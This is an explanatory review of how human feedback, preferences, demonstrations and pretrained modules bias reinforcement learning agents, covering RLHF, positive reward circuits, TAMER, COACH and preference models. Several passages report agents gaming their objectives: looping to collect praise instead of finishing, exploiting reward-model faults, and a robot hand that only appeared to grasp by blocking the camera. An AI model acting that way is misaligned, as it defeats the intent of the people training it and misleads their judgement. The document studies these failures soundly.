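# How human guidance biases learning agents: feedback, goals, labels and pretrained modules

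## What guidance do people give learning agents, and when is it biased?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The agent doesn't need to be given the right answers in advance, but in practice people steer almost every such system. They score what it does, choose between its outputs, set its goals, demonstrate the task, or build it from components that someone trained earlier. All of this is guidance, and a person who supplies it is a teacher. Guidance is biased when it pushes learning in a consistent direction away from what the teacher intended.

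### A robot that clears a table

Suppose a household robot has to clear the table after dinner. Its state at any moment includes the positions of the plates, the glasses and its own arm. Each action it takes, such as closing its gripper, leads to a new state. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and usually consists of probabilities. For example, when a glass is near the edge of the table, the robot might reach for the glass eight times in ten and for the nearest plate otherwise. A reward function assigns a number to each step. In this example, the designer has chosen a very simple one that gives 10 points when the last dish is in the dishwasher and nothing before that.

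The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the total reward from a given point onward. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step. With γ = 0.9, the 10 points are worth 5.9 when they are five steps away and 1.2 when they are twenty steps away, so the robot gains by working fast. With γ = 1, delay makes no difference unless the designer includes a penalty for it in the reward. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, uses no discount factor. Time still matters because the system learns to predict how many steps remain before success.

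When a reward comes only at the end, the agent has to work out which of several hundred actions earned or lost it, a problem called credit assignment. The agent usually does this with the help of a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state in which the agent took it. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of a robot that fails to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at a bad angle much earlier. A good value function drops at the grip, not at the failed insertion. The agent also has to explore by trying actions that don't currently look best, since it learns nothing about actions it never takes.

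### Where guidance enters

The 10-point reward is the same whether or not the robot breaks glasses, and a robot that starts by moving at random may never earn it. Teachers address such problems in several ways, each affecting a different part of the learning process.

With evaluative feedback, the teacher watches the robot and praises, punishes or scores what it does. The score typically enters the objective, the quantity the agent tries to maximise, by replacing the reward function or adding to it. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) describes an early case, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated agent learned to bake a cake. An onlooker could draw a green bar for approval or a red one for disapproval, and the length of the bar set the size of the extra reward.

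Preference comparisons require less from the teacher, who watches two clips of the robot at work and picks the better one. The learner infers a reward function from many such choices, so this guidance also enters the objective. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best-known system of this kind showed people clips of one to two seconds and could learn from as few as one judgement per 100 agent actions.

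Teachers can also write down the goal. The 10-point rule is a hand-written reward function, and adding a point for each dish along the way would refine it. Bignold and colleagues describe how two researchers taught a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a target by rewarding it for heading in the right direction. The agent learned faster this way than when it was rewarded only for arriving. A teacher who tells the robot to do the glasses first is setting a subgoal, which also affects exploration because it determines which part of the problem the robot practises.

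Demonstrations serve as training data. The teacher drives the robot's arm by remote control, and the recording pairs each situation with an action. In behavioural cloning, the learner fits a policy to those pairs. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated actions good ones, so the demonstration also shapes the objective. Other labels, such as a mark of success or failure on each attempt or an outline around every plate in a photograph, work in a similar way. Advice given during learning mostly steers exploration. Bignold and colleagues discuss a simulated robot that learned to clean a table while a trainer gave it spoken and visual cues, which the software merged into a single recommended action for the current state.

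Pretrained modules guide an agent by shaping its representation, the form in which it receives its situation. Suppose the robot's image encoder, trained on other pictures, turns a table with a clear glass on it and a bare table into the same numbers. As long as the encoder stays fixed, no amount of praise can teach the robot to pick up the glass.

Working systems mix these kinds of guidance. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence began with a pretrained vision-language model and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The robot then attempted each new task on its own. People labelled the outcome of every attempt, which determined the reward, and an expert sometimes took over by remote control to correct a mistake. They trained a value function on all of this, and trained the policy on both good and bad actions, with an extra input that marked which actions had a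 high advantage. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But if the trained robot behaves oddly, the cause could be the demonstrations, the outcome labels, the expert's corrections or the vision-language model. The cause may be even harder to trace in the company's later model, *π0.7* (2026), which recombines skills from different tasks to do things absent from its training data.

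Surveys of the field cut it up differently, according to what their authors were after. Zhang and colleagues count five forms of guidance: evaluative feedback, preferences, high-level goals, demonstrations that show states but not actions, and human attention, such as a record of where a driver looks. They leave ordinary reward functions and step-by-step demonstrations to one side, because they were surveying the alternatives to these. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 141 papers and describe any piece of feedback along nine dimensions:

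- **The person:** what the teacher intends, whether the expression is explicit or implicit, and whether the teacher volunteers it or answers a query.
- **The interface:** whether the feedback concerns one behaviour or compares several, whether it addresses whole behaviours or features of them, and whether the teacher has seen the behaviour or only imagines it.
- **The model:** how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how many options the teacher has, and whether there is any other source of reward.

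They add seven qualities of good feedback: expressiveness, ease, definiteness, context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. Neither scheme has a separate category for pretrained modules. Bignold and colleagues come closest, since they count behaviour learned on an earlier task as outside help.

### From judgements to a policy in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made human judgement central to the training of language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as three steps that follow the model's initial training on text.

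First, raters judge the model's outputs, most often by choosing the better of two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A person asked two models who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the recorded choice does not show which of these properties led to the preference.

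In the second step, the developer fits a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge an output. It is often a pretrained language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. This adjustment relies on a preference model, an assumption about how a rater's hidden values produce choices. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the fit.

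The third step is to optimise the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model standing in for the raters. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, which in words is

average predicted reward − τ × (divergence from the reference policy)

The reference policy is typically the model before this step. The divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from it, and τ sets how heavily that change is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy may find outputs that score well by exploiting the reward model's faults.

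The same steps work for the table-clearing robot, with clips in place of answers, and developers often repeat them. Direct preference optimisation shortens the process by skipping the separate reward model and adjusting the policy directly from the comparisons. This removes one source of error, but the raters' biases still reach the policy. A reward model saves people a lot of work because it can score any number of new outputs without more human ratings, but it also reproduces any consistent bias in the raters' judgements.

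### Bias, noise and two other meanings

Suppose many people rate one run of the table-clearing robot, and the run deserves 70 points out of 100. The ratings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 points around their average. They are also biased, since all the raters tend to score 3 points too high, perhaps because the arm moves gracefully. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so averaging 100 ratings reduces it to 10/√100 = 1 point, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.1. The bias stays at 3 points however many ratings are averaged, so the average approaches 73 instead of 70. In this example, the bias is larger than the random error once there are at least 12 ratings.

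Casper and colleagues model feedback as a function of the person, the output and a random term. Collecting more data of the same kind averages away only the random term. What counts as random depends on who does the rating. If a robot learns from a single owner, that owner's strictness is bias, but among a thousand raters, the strict and the lenient may largely offset one another. Errors that the raters share do not cancel out in this way. For example, Casper and colleagues note that raters asked to select text that satisfies certain constraints can come to prefer evasive answers.

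Not every shift does harm. If the raters add 3 points to every run, a comparison between two runs comes out as it would have anyway. The trouble starts when the 3 points go only to graceful runs, because the robot can then earn them by being graceful instead of by clearing dishes. (Adding a constant to every single step can also do damage, since the agent sums rewards over time.)

Inductive bias, a different sense of the word, means the assumptions that any learner needs to generalise beyond its data, so nobody should want to remove it. Suppose a robot that has cleared 200 white plates meets a blue bowl. Its experience fits the rules "clear all crockery" and "clear white plates" equally well, so it needs a prior assumption, for instance that colour matters little, to choose between them. Inductive bias can still lead to bias in the other sense, because a learner that makes a wrong assumption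 about how people give feedback can derive a biased policy from accurate feedback.

In everyday speech, bias mostly means prejudice against a group of people. That is one case of the error described above, in which the direction of the error depends on the group. A preference for graceful robot arms is also bias, though it harms no group. Casper and colleagues list both raters' harmful opinions and the selection of raters among the open problems of RLHF. OpenAI reported that roughly half of its raters for one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Casper and colleagues also cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though they add that the exact cause is unclear.

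### Biased relative to what?

The 3-point shift was easy to identify because the example stipulated a correct score of 70, but real cases seldom come with a correct answer. Suppose that after a week of demonstrations, the robot carries one plate at a time. If its owner wanted the table cleared quickly, the demonstrations have biased it towards slowness, but if the owner wanted to protect the old china, it has learned the task. The behaviour and the data are the same in both cases. A claim of bias therefore needs a stated intended task, meaning a description of what the teacher wants the agent to do that doesn't rely on the guidance being assessed.

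An agent that matches its demonstrations or pleases its raters can still be biased, because the guidance itself may not reflect what people want. The guidance therefore can't serve as the standard for judging bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer a machine to adopt. For example, a person may stack six plates and carry them off quickly, but not want a robot to do the same.

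Sometimes there is no single intended task. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function may not exist for matters of taste, and that two members of a household may want the same book on different shelves. We can still ask whether the robot is biased relative to what a particular person wants, or to a compromise both have accepted, but not whether it is biased without reference to either. Measuring bias in practice also requires a standard. Metz and colleagues observe that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward, and they recommend comparing the feedback with reference cases whose correct labels are already known.

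### Three places where bias arises

Bias can arise in the person, in the interface between person and machine, or in the learner's interpretation of what the person did. The remedy depends on the source. Correcting a bias in the person may require different teachers or questions, while correcting one in the interface may require a second camera. If the bias is in the interpretation, changing the algorithm may be enough, without collecting new data.

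Metz and colleagues list several personal biases that earlier studies had established. People tend to give more positive than negative ratings, and their judgement of one item depends on the items before it. When rating language models' answers, they lean towards those that are long or sound expert.

The interface can mislead a teacher whose judgement is sound. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, judging its attempts from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The raters correctly judged what they could see, but the hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object instead of moving to the object, because the two looked the same on screen. Remote control raises a related difficulty for demonstrations. Amin and colleagues wanted their robot to become faster than a human operator steering it, which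 a policy cannot learn by only copying the operator.

Interpretation is the least visible of the three, since the agent may misinterpret a teacher who does everything right and sees everything relevant. For example, one system that Zhang and colleagues describe counted approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and no response as 0. This suits a teacher who comments on good and bad actions alike. But some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mostly punish mistakes and let correct actions pass, and for the second group silence amounts to approval. Zhang and colleagues also report an experiment in which the researchers changed what silence meant by telling trainers that the agent would take it as positive or as negative. The agent did well only if its interpretation of silence changed to match.

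## Why do praise and punishment mislead an agent that maximises reward?

The simplest way to learn from praise and punishment is to turn them into numbers, such as +1 and −1, and let the agent maximise the total. Any standard reinforcement learner can do this. This approach works as long as people give praise and punishment the way a well-designed reward function assigns reward, but researchers who recorded people's feedback found that they don't.

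### Eighteen people teach a simulated cook

Thomaz and Breazeal, in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, asked 18 people to train Sophie, the agent in the cake-baking simulation Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The trainers could only send scores between −1 and +1 with the mouse, attached either to the whole scene or to a single object. Each person earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could make alone afterwards. Sophie's learning algorithm was standard, with a discount factor of 0.75, and it treated every score as ordinary reward.

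Most people gave more positive than negative scores, even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still performing badly. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest two explanations. People may feel that a learner needs encouragement, and a few participants said they expected Sophie to learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, punishment may have seemed useless, because a learner of this kind shows its effect only when it returns to the same state. That can take a long time, so people may have concluded that Sophie was ignoring them. In that case, the bias would come from the interface rather than the person.

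Many trainers also used scores to suggest what Sophie should do next. An empty bowl on the shelf plays no part in any step she has completed, so a score attached to it can only be a hint about what to pick up next. Of the 18 trainers, 15 sent at least one score of this kind, and more than half sent a substantial number. The algorithm credited these scores to whatever Sophie had just done, so a trainer who wanted her to pick up the bowl might instead have rewarded her for putting down the spoon.

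People gave more scores per action over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and Breazeal had expected the number to fall. Many participants said they gave more feedback once they concluded it was helping. They scored single objects less often over time because they noticed that these scores had no special effect. In response, the researchers let trainers point to an object by right-clicking it. Sophie then chooses among the actions that involve that object, and the scores keep their original role.

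### Loops that pay better than finishing

Extra praise would be harmless if the agent received one score for a whole run, but an agent that collects scores at every step can earn more by making the run longer. Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot gives +2 when it picks up a plate and −1 when it puts the plate back on the table. Each time the robot picks up a plate and puts it back, it earns +1 over two steps, or 0.5 per step. Putting the last dish in the dishwasher ends the task and stops the praise, so the robot can earn more by repeating these two steps than by finishing.

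Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such a loop a positive circuit: a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started and earns more praise than punishment on the way. If the loop pays an average of r per step, repeating it forever has a return of

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 50. The paper prints 100, which its authors later corrected. To make finishing worthwhile, the owner would have to reward the final step with roughly 50 points, or fifty presses of a key worth one point each. With γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 5, and with γ = 0 the agent counts only the 0.5 for its next step. With γ = 1 the return grows without limit, so no final reward is large enough and the best policy is never to finish.

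Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem without mentioning it. Knox and Stone found that every previous system trained on human reward had discounted the future more heavily than usual in reinforcement learning, often with a γ between 0.7 and 0.9. One system used a γ of 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

Positive circuits matter only if real trainers give enough positive reward to create them. Knox and Stone examined the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to solve mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of these trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines in a game.

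The researchers then fitted a model to each of the 19 mountain car trainers' records to predict the person's score for any state and action. They trained new agents on these models with 15 different discount factors, giving each agent 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents had still learned to collect reward, since for every model the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per attempt than the agent with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models at γ = 1, and each was going round in circles.

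The 19 people had originally trained agents that considered only immediate feedback. Because trainers adapt to the learner, they might have scored a far-sighted agent differently. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained an agent live in a maze of 30 squares, and each agent used one of five discount factors (γ) throughout. Agents succeeded less often as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was clear despite groups of only seven to ten people, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not statistically significant. Trainers did adapt, and most gave more punishment than praise when γ was 0.99 or 1. But this was often not enough, since 35 of the 42 reward models still contained a positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who gave more punishment than praise.

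One could subtract a constant so that every score is negative, which would make the agent hurry to the end. The trouble is that any ending would then do. A robot that loses a point at every step gains by tipping over the table, if that ends the task. Knox and Stone wanted a method that works without knowing in advance which endings are good. (Hand-written bonuses can create loops too, and potential-based shaping is a way of designing bonuses that prevents this.)

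Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, instead removed the ending, so an agent that reached the goal reappeared at the start and continued to earn reward. Reaching the goal no longer ended the praise, and a bonus spread evenly over all steps gave no policy an advantage. With 20 to 23 people per group, success was now similar at every γ below 1. Far-sighted agents also learned more about the task. When the researchers blocked the best route after training, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, while no agent with γ at 0 or 0.7 did.

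This remedy depended on the maze being small enough for the agent to recompute the value of every square about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, learners mostly update the states near their current position. When Knox and Stone tested a learner of this kind, the median number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that generous reward is again responsible. Unvisited squares keep their starting value of 0, while praise raises the value of visited ones, so the agent keeps returning to familiar places.

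Knox and Stone also tested both learners in a maze with a pit near the start and a real ending. The cruder learner succeeded more often than the precise one, probably because it was worse at finding the loops. A better optimiser can do more harm when the objective is wrong. For practical use at the time, they recommended agents that use only immediate feedback.

### Payment or comment

Trainers may leave these loops open because they are careless, or because they don't intend praise as something to collect. Ho, Littman and colleagues compared two readings of feedback in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. In the first, praise is a reward, and the learner should collect as much of it as possible. In the second, praise means that the action was right, and the learner should do what is right regardless of how much praise follows. Only a learner that treats praise as a reward to collect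 will exploit a positive circuit.

The researchers asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person saw 24 dogs make one move apiece and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Together the moves covered the whole map, including a six-step loop that followed the path and then cut back through the garden. For 36 of the 39 people, the scores around the loop added up to a net reward. The average was +1.20.

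When asked, 92% of people said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so they probably didn't think dogs were too short-sighted to use the loop. They left it open anyway, which makes sense if they expected the dog to take praise as a comment on its behaviour.

One weakness of this experiment is that nobody saw a dog walk the whole loop. In a second experiment, 37 people taught a single dog over eight simulated days, and on the last day it walked all six steps. 24 of them gave a net reward, and the average fell to +0.67. Praise for correct steps had shrunk as the dog improved, but it stayed positive. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stopped giving a net reward for the loop after watching a dog exploit it.

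Reading praise as a comment does not solve everything either. In the first experiment, 17 people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as that reading predicts. Another 17 tended to approve of any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house. A learner that reads this approval as a comment will conclude that walking towards the door and away from it are both right. Only one person gave feedback that would suit a reward maximiser.

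In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that evaluative feedback works best as information about the value of an action. They give the example of a writer, Allen, whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work, because he now finds them satisfying. A learner that wrote clearly only to get praise would stop when the praise stopped. On this view, a machine that maximises praise differs from human learners in a way that teachers have no reason to expect.

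### The same step, praised and punished

Both readings so far assume that an action in a given situation always earns the same score, whoever performs it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

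Each participant trained one dog for three rounds. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the scores for its first step, on a scale from −50 to +50. The average was +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. So, on average, participants mildly praised the same step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it when it did not.

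Individual scores varied widely, and the evidence that the first average lies above zero is modest. The results also don't fit the idea that people rated only improvement. A dog that repeats its usual detour has not improved or worsened, so its score should have been near zero, but it received the lowest average of the three. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant. People seem to have judged the dog partly against its past and partly against the task. The evidence is firm that feedback depends on the learner's current policy. A reward model fitted to early praise may therefore be wrong later in training, even if the teacher still wants the same behaviour.

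More recent evidence is consistent with this. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. Participants sometimes judged the robot against the task, noting for instance that it failed to touch the box, and sometimes against its own earlier behaviour, noting for instance that its aim had improved. The study involved no live teaching, so participants were describing what they would do.

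### TAMER and COACH

Two well-known algorithms replace the idea of praise as payment with different assumptions about the teacher. The first is TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. As Knox and Stone describe it, TAMER works as follows:

1. It divides each score among the agent's most recent actions, to allow for the teacher's reaction time.
2. It fits a model that predicts the teacher's score for any action in any state.
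3. It chooses the action with the highest predicted score and ignores everything that might follow.

The last step is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The agent never adds up scores over time, so a loop accumulates no value. But the teacher then has to judge the behaviour step by step. If an owner praises a TAMER robot only once, after the table is clear, the robot learns little except that its last few movements were good.

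TAMER also assumes that an action's score doesn't change as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how training can fail when it does. They trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many rapid rewards. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. It promptly drove forward. Suppose the robot had predicted a score of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. The trainer means a reward of 1 as praise, but because it is lower than the predicted 5, it reduces the prediction for staying. If that prediction drops below 3, the robot moves.

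MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for teachers whose feedback changes as the agent learns. It treats a teacher's score as an estimate of the action's advantage over the agent's current behaviour. Suppose three actions have values of 2, 5 and 9. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 5 − 2 = +3, so the teacher should praise it. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 9 = −4, so the teacher should punish it. An action that the agent already takes every time has an advantage of zero, so praise for it should fade.

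COACH needs no model of the teacher's scores. After each piece of feedback, it adjusts the policy directly:

change in policy = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

In COACH, any positive score, however small, makes the action more likely, so the weak praise that misled TAMER does no damage. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum if the teacher's scores match the advantage. On the TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three and failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. This comparison is more a demonstration than a fair test, because the trainer was a co-author of the paper and deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH is designed for.

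A teacher with a fixed standard can mislead COACH. Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot says "good" whenever a plate arrives unbroken, whichever way the robot went. COACH treats each "good" as a sign that the route was better than the robot's usual behaviour, so the robot takes that route more often and gets more praise for it. It can then settle on the long way round just because it tried that first. The 17 dog trainers who approved of any step on the path would cause the same problem. COACH also relies on teachers knowing what the learner currently does, which they can only guess from watching it.

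### Late feedback and silence

Feedback always arrives after the action it judges, usually 0.2 to 0.8 seconds later according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 further decisions before the feedback arrived. A learner that credits the latest action will therefore always credit one that came too late, which makes the error a bias and not just noise. For example, if a robot sets down a glass and turns away, the learner may credit the turn with the praise meant for setting down the glass.

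TAMER spreads the score over a window of recent actions, which ran from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the score in the TurtleBot comparison. COACH applies the score to the action a fixed time earlier, 0.198 seconds in this case, and also to the actions before that, giving older ones less weight. The trainer could press a different button to make the score reach further back, which was useful for rewarding a whole sequence of movements. Both methods can still credit the wrong action if a teacher is slower than the designer assumed, or is using the score to encourage a future action, as Sophie's trainers did.

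Designers must also decide how an agent should interpret silence. Under COACH, no feedback means no change in the policy. For the mountain car experiments, Knox and Stone updated the TAMER model only when a score arrived, so silence had no effect. In the maze, they updated it at every step and counted an action without feedback as a zero. An agent trained this way can gradually lose a behaviour if its teacher stops praising it once it becomes routine.

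Some people in the study by Hilpert and colleagues said they would withhold feedback on purpose, for example to avoid disturbing a robot that had begun to find the best path. Hilpert and colleagues treat this withholding as a teaching signal in its own right. In other cases, people proposed to leave the robot alone so that it could explore, or had run out of ideas. A learner that receives only scores cannot distinguish these silences from one another, or from the silence of a teacher who has looked away.

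### Teachers who misjudge the learner

Teachers adjust their feedback to what they think the learner knows, and they can be wrong. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot's gaze or scripted responses made it seem to be learning when it was not. People responded by exaggerating their demonstrations and changing their timing, to no effect. The same illusion could distort praise, because a teacher who believes the robot has mastered a step may stop praising the robot for it while it still gets the step right only occasionally.

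Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure such misunderstandings and reduce them. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. The robot learned from what the tokens had in common, or from how they all differed. Before each lesson, people typed what they meant to teach, and a language model matched their words to the list of concepts that the robot could learn. The mismatch score is

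1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended ÷ all concepts learned)

If someone means to teach "large" but shows three small tokens, the robot learns "small" and the score is 1, which means a complete mismatch. However, the score does not count intended concepts that the robot failed to learn.

One group received feedback based on this score, a second heard only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third received no feedback. On average, they taught 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88 concepts out of 13. The difference between the first two groups only just reached significance on a one-sided test. When asked whether they had a correct picture of how the robot learned, the first group gave an average of 2.06 on a five-point scale, slightly below the other two. These answers don't support Richter and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback also improved people's understanding of the robot.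 The first group may have taught better because they received less false encouragement, without working out how the robot learned. The participants taught by example, so the experiment doesn't show whether such feedback would also change how people use praise.

### Choosing among several teachers

An agent with several teachers faces a further problem if it has to decide which one to follow. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) studied this with five simulated teachers, each a program that had learned to reach the same goal under its own reward function. The most generous teacher had learned with 100 points for the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step, and the one it calls conservative with 5 points and a penalty of 0.05. The student followed whichever teacher had the highest accumulated reward so far. It chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time and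 the generous one 1.49% of the time.

Mesto and Cruz interpret this as emerging risk aversion and suggest that it could make robots safer. In the simpler mechanism they propose, the student rarely reaches the goal early on, so the totals consist mostly of step penalties, and the teacher with small penalties has the higher total. The student then consults that teacher more often, which gives that teacher more chances to add to its total.

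This can't be the whole explanation, because another teacher had a smaller step penalty, 0.01, and a larger goal reward, 10 points. Both should have favoured it, but the three remaining teachers together received only 5.35% of the choices. The teachers also differed in where they started training and how much they explored, so the quality of their advice may have differed too. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that learning agents prefer cautious teachers, but it shows how a selection rule can introduce its own bias. The student compared running totals from teachers who scored on different scales, and each choice affected the totals used for the next one.

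## What does a choice between two behaviours tell the learner?

Scores depend on the scale each teacher has in mind, and the student in Mesto and Cruz's simulation went wrong partly because its teachers used different ones. Comparisons avoid this problem, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still pick the same clip. But a choice doesn't show how much better the chosen clip was, or why. The learner uses a preference model to turn choices into rewards, and if that model is wrong about how people choose, the learned reward will be biased even when every rater is careful and honest.

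### From choices to rewards

Most systems give each behaviour a score and use the same formula for the probability that a rater picks A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, also known as the Boltzmann or logistic model. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the rater picks the option with the higher score. With β = 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring option 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point and 98% of the time when it leads by 4. If the scores are equal, the rater picks each option 50% of the time. With β = 0 the rater always chooses at random, and with a very large β the rater almost never picks the lower-scoring option. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) mostly leave β at 1 and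 let the size of the rewards adjust.

The learner starts with arbitrary rewards, computes the probability they give to each choice the raters made, and changes them to reduce the loss:

loss = −sum over all comparisons of log P(the choice the rater made)

A choice that the current rewards predicted with 98% probability adds 0.02 to the loss. A choice predicted with 50% probability adds 0.69, and one predicted with 2% probability adds about 4. Training therefore mostly corrects the rewards that predicted choices badly.

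The formula assumes that a rater's choice depends on one score per behaviour, and that raters make fewer mistakes as the gap between scores grows. The learner also has to assume what the score consists of. Because it uses these assumptions to infer rewards from choices, any error in them leads to errors in the inferred rewards.

### What the rater might be comparing

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and its goal is five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Most people would prefer the first clip, but whether the learner predicts this depends on its preference model.

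The most common model uses the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that raters will split 50/50. The same problem arises with the table-clearing robot. If its only reward is 10 points for the last dish, nearly every short clip has a partial return of 0, whether the robot is carrying a plate to the dishwasher or back to the table.

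Knox and colleagues proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones:

regret = sum over steps of (value of the state − expected return after the action taken)

Both terms assume the best possible behaviour from then on. Regret is therefore the negative of the advantage measured against optimal behaviour, whereas COACH measures advantage against the agent's current behaviour. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. Each step away loses 2 points, one for the step and one for undoing it, so the second clip has a regret of 4. With β = 1, the model predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first clip.

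A third model uses the change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + value of the final state − value of the first state

The first clip starts five steps from the goal and ends three steps away, so its change is −2 − 3 + 5 = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its change is −2 − 7 + 5 = −4, and the prediction is again 98%.

If actions have predictable results, regret and change in expected return always give the same ranking of clips with the same starting point. The rankings can differ when results depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a one-in-twenty chance of paying 10. Buying it loses half a point on average, so a clip of someone buying a ticket has a regret of 0.5 even if the ticket wins. For a winning ticket, the change in expected return and the partial return are both +9. A rater who judges decisions will prefer a clip of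 someone who doesn't buy a ticket, while a rater who judges outcomes will prefer the clip of the winner.

Judgements of outcomes can also leave out information the agent needs. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points, next to a safe option worth 0. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11 points, but not if it is 9. A rater who compares outcomes and never errs will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the learner can't tell whether the prize is 11 or 9. If the rater sometimes errs, the learner can use the frequency of errors to estimate how far apart two outcomes are in value, but only if the errors follow the formula.

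### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues compared how well partial return and regret explain human choices. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where most moves cost money, reaching the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

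Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate every clip's partial return and regret. Regret predicted participants' choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well. On choices held back for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving the participants' actual choices probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%.

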